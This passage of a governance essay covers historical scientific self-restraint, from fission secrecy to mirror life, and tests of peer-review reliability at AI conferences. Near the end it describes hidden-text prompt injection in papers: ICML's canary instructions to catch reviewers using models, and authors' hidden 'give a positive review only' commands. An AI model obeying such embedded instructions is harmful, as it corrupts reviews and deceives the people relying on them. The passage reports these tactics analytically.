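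Whether companies can defend cooperation in court probably depends on what they agree to do. Sharing test methods or accident reports leaves each company free to compete and is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Limits on the pace of development, with penalties for breaking them, are much closer to what restraint requires in theory, but they are the hardest to defend without a statute.

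## Historical cases of scientists restraining their own research

Academic scientists seldom have to worry about antitrust law when they agree to limit their research, because they compete mainly for credit rather than customers. Since 1939 they have tried to restrain their research on nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, cryptography, bird flu, human embryo editing and mirror-image bacteria. The important facts in each case are who proposed the restraint, what sanction backed it, who broke or ignored it, and what replaced it.

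### Fission papers, 1939–40

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled the Nazis, saw that a nuclear chain reaction might work if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two. In 1935, before anyone knew of a nucleus that behaved this way, he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, as the versions Szilard then had in mind were, and found secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that restraint would strike many people as premature until it was "too late to take any action".

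German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls telling Joliot that physicists should publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard wrote more vaguely that steps might be necessary and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

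The Columbia group had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold the result back. Fermi disagreed, but after a long argument he accepted the majority view, much as Bostrom and colleagues would recommend, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists offered support, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

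Szilard could not punish anyone who refused. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree, because otherwise the Americans would know the French results without sharing their own. Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had thought up. They also worried that they might lose funding for nuclear power if others published first. A press release had wrongly suggested that American scientists had already announced the discovery. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish, and the same day his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After the estimate appeared, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

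Weart thinks Leo Szilard's 1939 plan to withhold fission research from publication nearly succeeded. After one group, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, refused and kept publishing, Fermi's side saw no secret left to keep, and Columbia released its papers too.

In 1940 the physicists tried again to keep results secret, one paper at a time. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Measurements by Fermi and Herbert Anderson had shown that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who ran the department's affairs, eventually made the same request. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of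 it.

In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, not having seen the connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send fission papers to his committee. The committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few people, and the journals would publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, and no government official took part. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. He also had the editors' cooperation, so an American physicist who disagreed had nowhere obvious to publish.

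The state took over when the Manhattan Project, the US bomb programme, began in June 1942. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, describe how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default.

Withholding fission papers also alerted Soviet physicists. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the drop in fission papers in the *Physical Review*, took it as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed Soviet officials harder. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear articles had disappeared from foreign journals. The news site Scientific Russia recounts that he concluded the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same. Publishing would have informed the Soviet physicists as well, and Weart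 suspects that the French paper of 1939 helped to start their programme. Still, rivals learn where to look when a field that used to publish a lot suddenly stops, and the same applies when a company goes quiet about one line of AI research.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to bacterial DNA. They planned to put it into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, but Berg dropped the plan after another scientist objected. The following year Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA at a conference. Biologists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

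In July 1974 Berg's committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until a conference could assess them. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, finds that everyone complied, though some disagreed. The committee could not formally punish violators, but it had prestige, since its members were among the best-known molecular biologists in the country and three journals printed their letter. The moratorium was also due to end with the conference, so everyone stood to lose the same few months.

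The need to publish may also have made cheating pointless. The equipment fitted on a laboratory bench, so a biologist could easily have done a forbidden experiment in private, but getting credit for it would have meant publishing it and revealing the violation. A company, by contrast, can profit from a discovery by using it in its own products without publishing it.

About 150 scientists and physicians met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), one of the four non-scientists invited recalls being there to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if an engineered organism escaped and did harm. The meeting ended the general moratorium and recommended that work continue under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.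 James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, all of whom were or became Nobel laureates, voted against the organisers' document. Watson had signed the moratorium letter but later changed his mind.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so researchers who broke them could lose funding. Some still did. In 1977 a group in San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene in a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the result. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding. Researchers who did not depend on the NIH followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to Grace, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence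 of safety came in. By 2015 they placed few limits on the research.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did not accept the scientists' rules unchanged. On the evening the NIH announced them, Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing. A review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules the council would accept. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that added a local biohazards committee and laboratory inspections to the federal requirements. Many biotechnology companies later moved to the city.

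### Who defined the risks at Asilomar

Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argue in *CRISPR Democracy* that scientists remember Asilomar too fondly. They object that the people who stood to gain most from lenient rules decided what counted as a risk. The organisers kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda and gave ecology little time, and nobody attended from the developing world. The participants considered whether a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory, but not what would happen when people released modified organisms on purpose. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff and colleagues see the later battles over genetically modified crops as the public raising the questions that Asilomar had left out.

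Benjamin Hurlbut has made the same criticism about human gene editing. His *Limits of Responsibility* (2015) describes biologists and ethicists who called themselves "interested stakeholders" and met privately in Napa, California, to start a discussion about editing embryos. *A prudent moratorium on editing our genes*, a related essay from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, argues that even a moratorium "bypasses democracy" unless it provides for the public to deliberate while it lasts.

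Asilomar's defenders argue that it worked. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the meeting let geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health, and that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since had endangered it. The narrow agenda also let a large meeting reach agreement in less than four days. *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (2017) presents both Asilomar and Napa as cases where self-regulation, combined with public deliberation, can lead to regulation. Jasanoff and colleagues, however, argue that American biologists used self-regulation as a tactic to head off legislation, so the lack of a national law is a poor measure of success.

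Much of the disagreement is about what Asilomar was for. It did well as a meeting on laboratory safety, but it did not adequately decide how society should use genetic engineering, which its organisers had not tried to do. Cambridge gives each side some support. Ordinary residents there questioned the scientists for months without driving the research away, which counts against the fear that public involvement would stifle it. But they started from the NIH guidelines, and they might not have done as well without them.

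The fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 took a much wider agenda, including biological weapons and AI. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that it produced no single statement. Over the next three months participants drafted and endorsed 27 separate "entreaties", each with the support of at least a tenth of those who had attended. In 1975 the NIH had one document to adopt, whereas no funder could simply adopt 27. (AI researchers had already borrowed the site in 2017 for a set of principles of their own.)

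One example from the 2025 discussions was Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left the sequences of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. According to Rice, within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the resulting model online.

### Cryptography, 1975–82

In cryptography, the pressure for restraint came from the government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the principles behind modern encryption. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had dominated the subject in the United States. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a coming symposium might break arms-export law. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA.

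Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman presented his students' papers himself because a court case would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor. Nobody prosecuted him. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

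Researchers also faced official pressure. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office lifted the order within months, after protests. Inman had a bill drafted to restrict cryptographic research, but it made no progress in Congress. In 1980 he told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals would seriously harm national security.

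The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group that year with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered a compulsory system but rejected it for two reasons. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives the fullest account.

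Under the scheme they proposed, the review worked as follows:

1. The NSA, after consulting the technical societies, decides which areas of research to cover.
2. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
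5. The author and the journal can ignore the result.

The scheme had no penalties of its own, though authors knew about the secrecy orders and the arms-export law. Davida, the only member to vote against it, wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the government would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

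By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It judged two of them sensitive and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair share of authors probably took part, but he does not say how many did not.

The NSA was not satisfied, and worried about the precedent and the risk of reviewing a paper at the same time as the journal. Above all, it feared a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough that would slip through and do serious damage. It had reason to, because a declassified NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs records that the agency had reviewed and approved a grant proposal from Ron Rivest without spotting the threat. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption systems in the world. A similar fear arose in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI restricted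 access to cryptographic weaknesses that their models had found.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work in other fields, for three reasons. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its reviewers could judge a paper's consequences. And few papers caused a problem. AI research is clearly too big a field to meet the first condition, since one large conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year. Few companies train frontier models, but they have usually learned the important results long before anyone drafts a paper.

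Voluntary review of cryptography research lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart because the uses of cryptography grew so rapidly, which makes it an early case of a field outgrowing its voluntary controls. The NSA relied instead on its influence over research funding and technical standards. It had already pushed IBM to shorten the key in the national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise cut that number by a factor of 256.

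Both sides later had regrets. Inman said that foreign governments took up the academics' ideas more slowly than he had feared, and that today he would want companies to have strong encryption sooner. Hellman still thinks he was right about the need for encryption, but he admits that he listened to his ego during the dispute, recalling that he thought, "Forget about what's right. Go with this".

### Bird flu, 2011–13

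In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the published papers, but it could not require them to. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, with no formal penalty for breaking it.

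The researchers extended the pause to a full year, and nobody is known to have broken it. A World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position on censoring them, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal.

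By the time the panel saw the work, the virus existed, several people had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Checking proposals before funding them would have been more useful, and the US government took steps to do this in 2013. After accidents at federal laboratories, it suspended funding in October 2014 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the suspension with a special review. In May 2025 an executive order halted such funding again while officials wrote a new policy.

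The researchers also ended the pause themselves, announcing that it had served its purpose. Under this purely collegial control, people whose careers depended on resuming the work decided when to resume it.

### Gene-edited babies, 2018

CRISPR allowed scientists to alter human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit. After the Napa meeting in January 2015, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another of Asilomar's organisers, called for a worldwide moratorium on such alterations. Finneran (2019) notes that the US, British and Chinese academies then planned an international summit for that December. The summit's organisers accepted laboratory research on embryos, but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an altered embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement.

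This statement carried no sanctions. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged his ethics-review documents. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none spoke out publicly. The ostracism that Rob Reich described therefore began only after the twins were born, and He received a three-year prison sentence in December 2019.

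The norm may have looked weaker to He Jiankui. Hurlbut (2019) quotes an interview in which He said that a famous scientist had told him not to worry about the ethics, since "in five years, ten years, everything will change". He had a motive to spread the blame, and nobody has confirmed the remark. But within days of the news, the organisers of the second summit condemned his experiment and in the same statement called for a "translational pathway" towards editing embryos. The rule he broke was closer to "not yet" than to "never", and an ambitious scientist can persuade himself that such a rule no longer applies.

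In 2019 a group of scientists, including Berg, asked governments themselves to commit to a moratorium on editing embryos for reproduction. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, starting in 2021. In 2023 the organizers of the third summit said that editing embryos for reproduction remained unacceptable for the time being.

### Mirror life, 2024–26

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warn that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those defences depend on recognising molecular shapes. The viruses that normally prey on bacteria would not infect it,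 and it could spread like an invasive species.

Some of the signatories had hoped to build mirror bacteria, and the NSF had awarded $4 million towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes traces part of the change to the funder Open Philanthropy, whose biosecurity staff suggested looking into the danger. Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT, later a signatory, to study biosecurity risks including this one.

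Besides asking scientists not to build a mirror organism, Adamala and colleagues want funders to refuse such projects and nobody to assemble a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring sales of mirror DNA components. They would let work on individual mirror molecules continue, since these cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

Biologists give up little by not creating mirror bacteria. Manufacturers can make mirror molecules without them, and the ability to create the bacteria was at least a decade away when the warning appeared. Frontier AI companies that held back would be giving up products they could sell this year.

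The main sanction against creating mirror organisms so far is withheld funding. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several US funders have ruled out paying for them, while the UK's public research funder has only added the topic to its guidance on misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls this disappointing because he thinks a ban on deliberately creating mirror life would be easy to accept.

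Two of the signatories write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. They add that nearly 100 people signed an appeal against creating them after the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also knew of no group trying to create them as of July 2026.

Some scientists dispute the size of the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly and die out, and he is unconvinced by a warning issued so far in advance. The evidence is still thin in places. Computer simulations suggest few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Fady says scientists have yet to check properly whether immune systems would fail to detect them.

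A harder dispute is about where research should stop. Ribosomes assemble proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if it were never put into a cell. The geneticist George Church, who also signed the warning, thinks research may have already gone too far. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could start from published work.

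No binding rule has replaced the scientists' request. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that further progress could let a wider range of people try. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) confirm in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, that nobody has made it yet. RAND estimates that it is ten to thirty years away. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends engaging China in particular and calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", a view the Soviet reaction in the 1940s would support. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health agree that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe finds that many of the people she consults think it is too early to act, the reaction Szilard predicted in 1935.

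### What six cases can show

| Case | Who proposed restraint | Sanction | Who broke or ignored it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and fellow refugees | None | Joliot's group | Breit's committee, then state secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg's committee | Disapproval of peers | Nobody known | NIH guidelines and local laws |
| Cryptography, 1981 | A study group that included the NSA's lawyer | None in the scheme itself | Davida dissented; no count of authors who stayed out | Influence over funding and standards |
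| H5N1, 2012 | 39 flu researchers (the pause); a federal advisory board (the cuts) | None | Nobody known (the pause); the journals printed in full | Review before funding |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Biologists and ethicists | Ostracism, afterwards | He Jiankui | Criminal law in China |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Refusal of grants by some funders | Nobody known | Nothing binding yet |

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by Aidinoff and Kaiser in *Issues in Science and Technology*, concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria "have rarely, if ever, proven sufficient". These cases fit that conclusion, but they are a poor sample because they are famous only because somebody spoke up and historians took an interest. The sample omits dangerous experiments that a few colleagues quietly agreed to drop, as well as fields where the danger was real and nobody proposed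 restraint. The first omission makes self-restraint look weaker than it is, and the second makes it look stronger.

The historical cases are also few. Three pauses on research itself (recombinant DNA, H5N1 and mirror life) have held without a known breach. If each pause had only a 37 per cent chance of holding, all three would still hold about one time in twenty, so the record is compatible with a chance anywhere from about 37 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The cases are not independent either. Berg and Baltimore took part in both the 1974 and 2015 efforts, and campaigners against mirror life returned to Asilomar to gather signatures.

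It is even harder to tell what restraint achieved. Withholding the carbon measurement may have slowed the German reactor programme, the clearest benefit among the six cases. The feared harms of recombinant DNA did not appear, but it is unclear whether the moratorium helped prevent them. Inman came to think that the NSA had worried too much.

Even so, the 1974 moratorium alone disproves the claim that competitive scientists can never stop, and Joliot's refusal and He's experiment show that one person or group can undo an agreement that nearly everyone else supports. The cases also differ in ways that fit the theory. Restraint held when it was brief or when scientists gave up little by stopping. Breit's committee succeeded once journal editors enforced its decisions.

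None of the six cases tested whether a company would restrain research that its income depended on. The closest example is the biotechnology industry of the late 1970s, when firms that took no NIH money followed the agency's guidelines anyway. But the guidelines let them continue most of their research, and Congress was considering legislation that would have bound them if they had refused.

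## How reliable peer review is, and how AI-written papers and reviews strain it

Gregory Breit's committee could keep fission papers out of print in 1940 because a few journal editors cooperated with it. AI research has no comparable group of editors. Its main outlets are large yearly conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Thousands of researchers review the papers, many while their own submissions are under review. The system's ability to stop a dangerous paper depends partly on how well it tells good papers from bad ones, which conference organisers have tested on their own reviewers.

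### One paper, two committees

Cortes and Lawrence were in charge of selecting papers for NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the test at NeurIPS 2021, which received 9,122 submissions. The committees did not know about the experiment. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and only one committee accepted another 203.

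Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by luck, so the overall rate of agreement is flattering. It is more useful to ask how many of one committee's acceptances the other would have rejected. Let a be the share of papers a committee accepts, averaged over the two, and d the share on which they disagree. The committees accept roughly equal numbers, so about half of the disputed papers, a share d/2, are ones that only the first committee accepted. Dividing by everything it accepted gives the fraction of its acceptances that the other committee rejects:

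(d/2)/a = d/(2a)

If the second committee accepted papers by lottery, it would reject any given paper with probability 1 − a, whatever the first had decided.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Acceptance rate, a | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement, d | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances the other committee rejects, d/(2a) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same figure under pure chance, 1 − a | 73.8% | 77.3% |

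Different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, which puts their agreement about a third of the way from random selection to perfect consistency. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it depends on only 87 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38 to 62 per cent. The 2021 figure may be a little high, since some authors responded only to the more favourable of their two sets of reviews.

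Many of the disputes were over borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, disagreement in 2021 fell from 23 to 16 per cent. They also showed each committee's chairs what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of responses the chairs called the paper a toss-up, in 45 per cent they stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent they conceded that the other committee was right. The committees agreed least on which papers deserved special prominence, choosing 29 and 25 papers with only three in common.

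Cortes and Lawrence attribute the noise to individual taste. After they corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. In their simulation with three such reviewers per paper, about 38 per cent of acceptances changed on a second run. Adding reviewers would help, but each extra one would help less than the last.

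Some disagreements were more serious. In 2021 one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted. In two more cases the committees disagreed on whether a flaw was fatal. They also flagged very few of the same papers for ethics review.

NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, but its committees became no less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) looks for a longer trend at ICLR, using public scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. It separates each paper's quality from reviewers' noise, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend, although yearly submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure is probably higher, because reviewers settled on the public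 scores after reading one another's comments. For NeurIPS 2021, the method predicts 21.9 per cent disagreement, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent of the papers that authors had not withdrawn.

Conferences have kept up with this growth largely by requiring authors to review, as ICML now does for qualified authors. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers in 2014, who read about four papers each. ICML 2026 had more than 17,000, who wrote about five reviews each for its main programme.

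Stable consistency offers only limited reassurance, though. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Two committees of hurried reviewers could also agree because both overlooked the same flaw. To measure how often reviewers miss flaws, an experimenter has to know in advance which flaws the papers contain.

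### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. In an experiment published in 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to print and inserted eight errors, including inconsistent statistics and an incomplete account of how the study had assigned its participants. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. *Peer review* (Smith 1997), an editorial by the BMJ's editor at the time, reports that the median reviewer spotted two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports did not change how many errors they caught.

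Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, sent 607 BMJ reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each paper. Reviewers trained in person or with a self-teaching package did only slightly better than those without training. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

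If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of catching a given error, and their misses are independent, three reviewers catch it 66 per cent of the time and four catch it 76 per cent. Real panels probably do worse on subtle errors, because reviewers tend to find the same obvious ones. In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other error.

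In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of 52 experiments on live peer review, Boudreau (2026) thinks these studies make review look worse than it is. They count only the errors a reviewer wrote down, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. In a 1998 study, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal a fictitious drug trial containing 23 errors. The reviewers missed 68 per cent of the major ones, but only 15 of 203 recommended accepting the paper. If three such reviewers voted independently, a majority would accept it about 1.5 per cent of the time.

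Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out bad submissions than at ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern at NeurIPS, where reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers.

This is a good reason to trust reviewers with a manuscript full of blunders, but a dangerous paper may contain none. Reviewers may also examine a result less closely when they like it. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent psychologists different versions of one article, all containing the same internal contradiction. About 71 per cent of reviewers noticed it when the results went against the article's hypothesis, and about 31 per cent when the results supported it. He had only 67 reviewers spread over five versions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the same is true in AI research, reviewers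 would be least careful with the results their field most hopes for.

AI conferences have produced less evidence of this kind. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, could find some of the planted flaws.

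### Reviewers who use AI

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and many reviewers now use language models. Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. Such estimates are rough. In a test on 50,156 reviews, five detectors often labelled a review as AI-written when a model had only polished a person's prose.

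Some conferences use AI openly. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 44,000 reviews. For half of them, a system built from five language models read the review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. An hour after the reviewer posted, the system sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. This cost about 50 cents per review.

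Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 per cent revised their review, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though those cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, at 32.3 per cent for papers in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent for the control group. This is not surprising, because the designers had told the system to sharpen existing criticisms and not to add new ones, so it would not point out flaws the reviewer had missed.

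Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative, and ICML 2026 tried to regulate this with two sets of rules. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Working with the organisers, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers to the ban from among those whose authors had accepted either set of rules. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of these papers and 26.5 per cent of those that stayed under the looser rules. Average scores out of 6 were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rules.

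The result is weak evidence that AI use does no harm, because the rules changed behaviour only modestly. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's software classed 48 per cent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 per cent under the looser rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. Fewer than one in ten of those eligible responded, and the organisers had excluded the reviewers they caught breaking the ban. *The AI review lottery*, an earlier study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, compared existing reviews instead of assigning rules and concluded that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and chances of acceptance.

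To enforce its ban on reviewers using language models, ICML hid text in each paper the ban covered before sending it to reviewers. The text instructed any model reading the paper to include two particular phrases in its answer. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a review containing both was almost certainly written by someone who had fed the paper to a model. They flagged about 1.5 per cent of some 53,000 reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers responsible.

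Offenders lost their own submissions, which is a severe sanction by collegial standards. But about fifteen times as many reviewers admitted breaking the ban as the trap flagged. This comparison is loose because the survey counted reviewers and the trap counted reviews. Anyone who knows about the trap can also avoid it by deleting the two phrases.

Some authors had already used hidden text for the opposite purpose. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints contained instructions to AI reviewers, such as "give a positive review only", hidden in white or tiny type. The trick works only when reviewers let a model judge the paper for them, so authors have more to gain from it as more reviewers do this.

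Some conferences have made AI reviews official. AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied them alongside human reviews in 2026. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews, not a replacement. In a survey of people who had reviewed for ICLR 2025, 56 per cent did not support official AI reviews.

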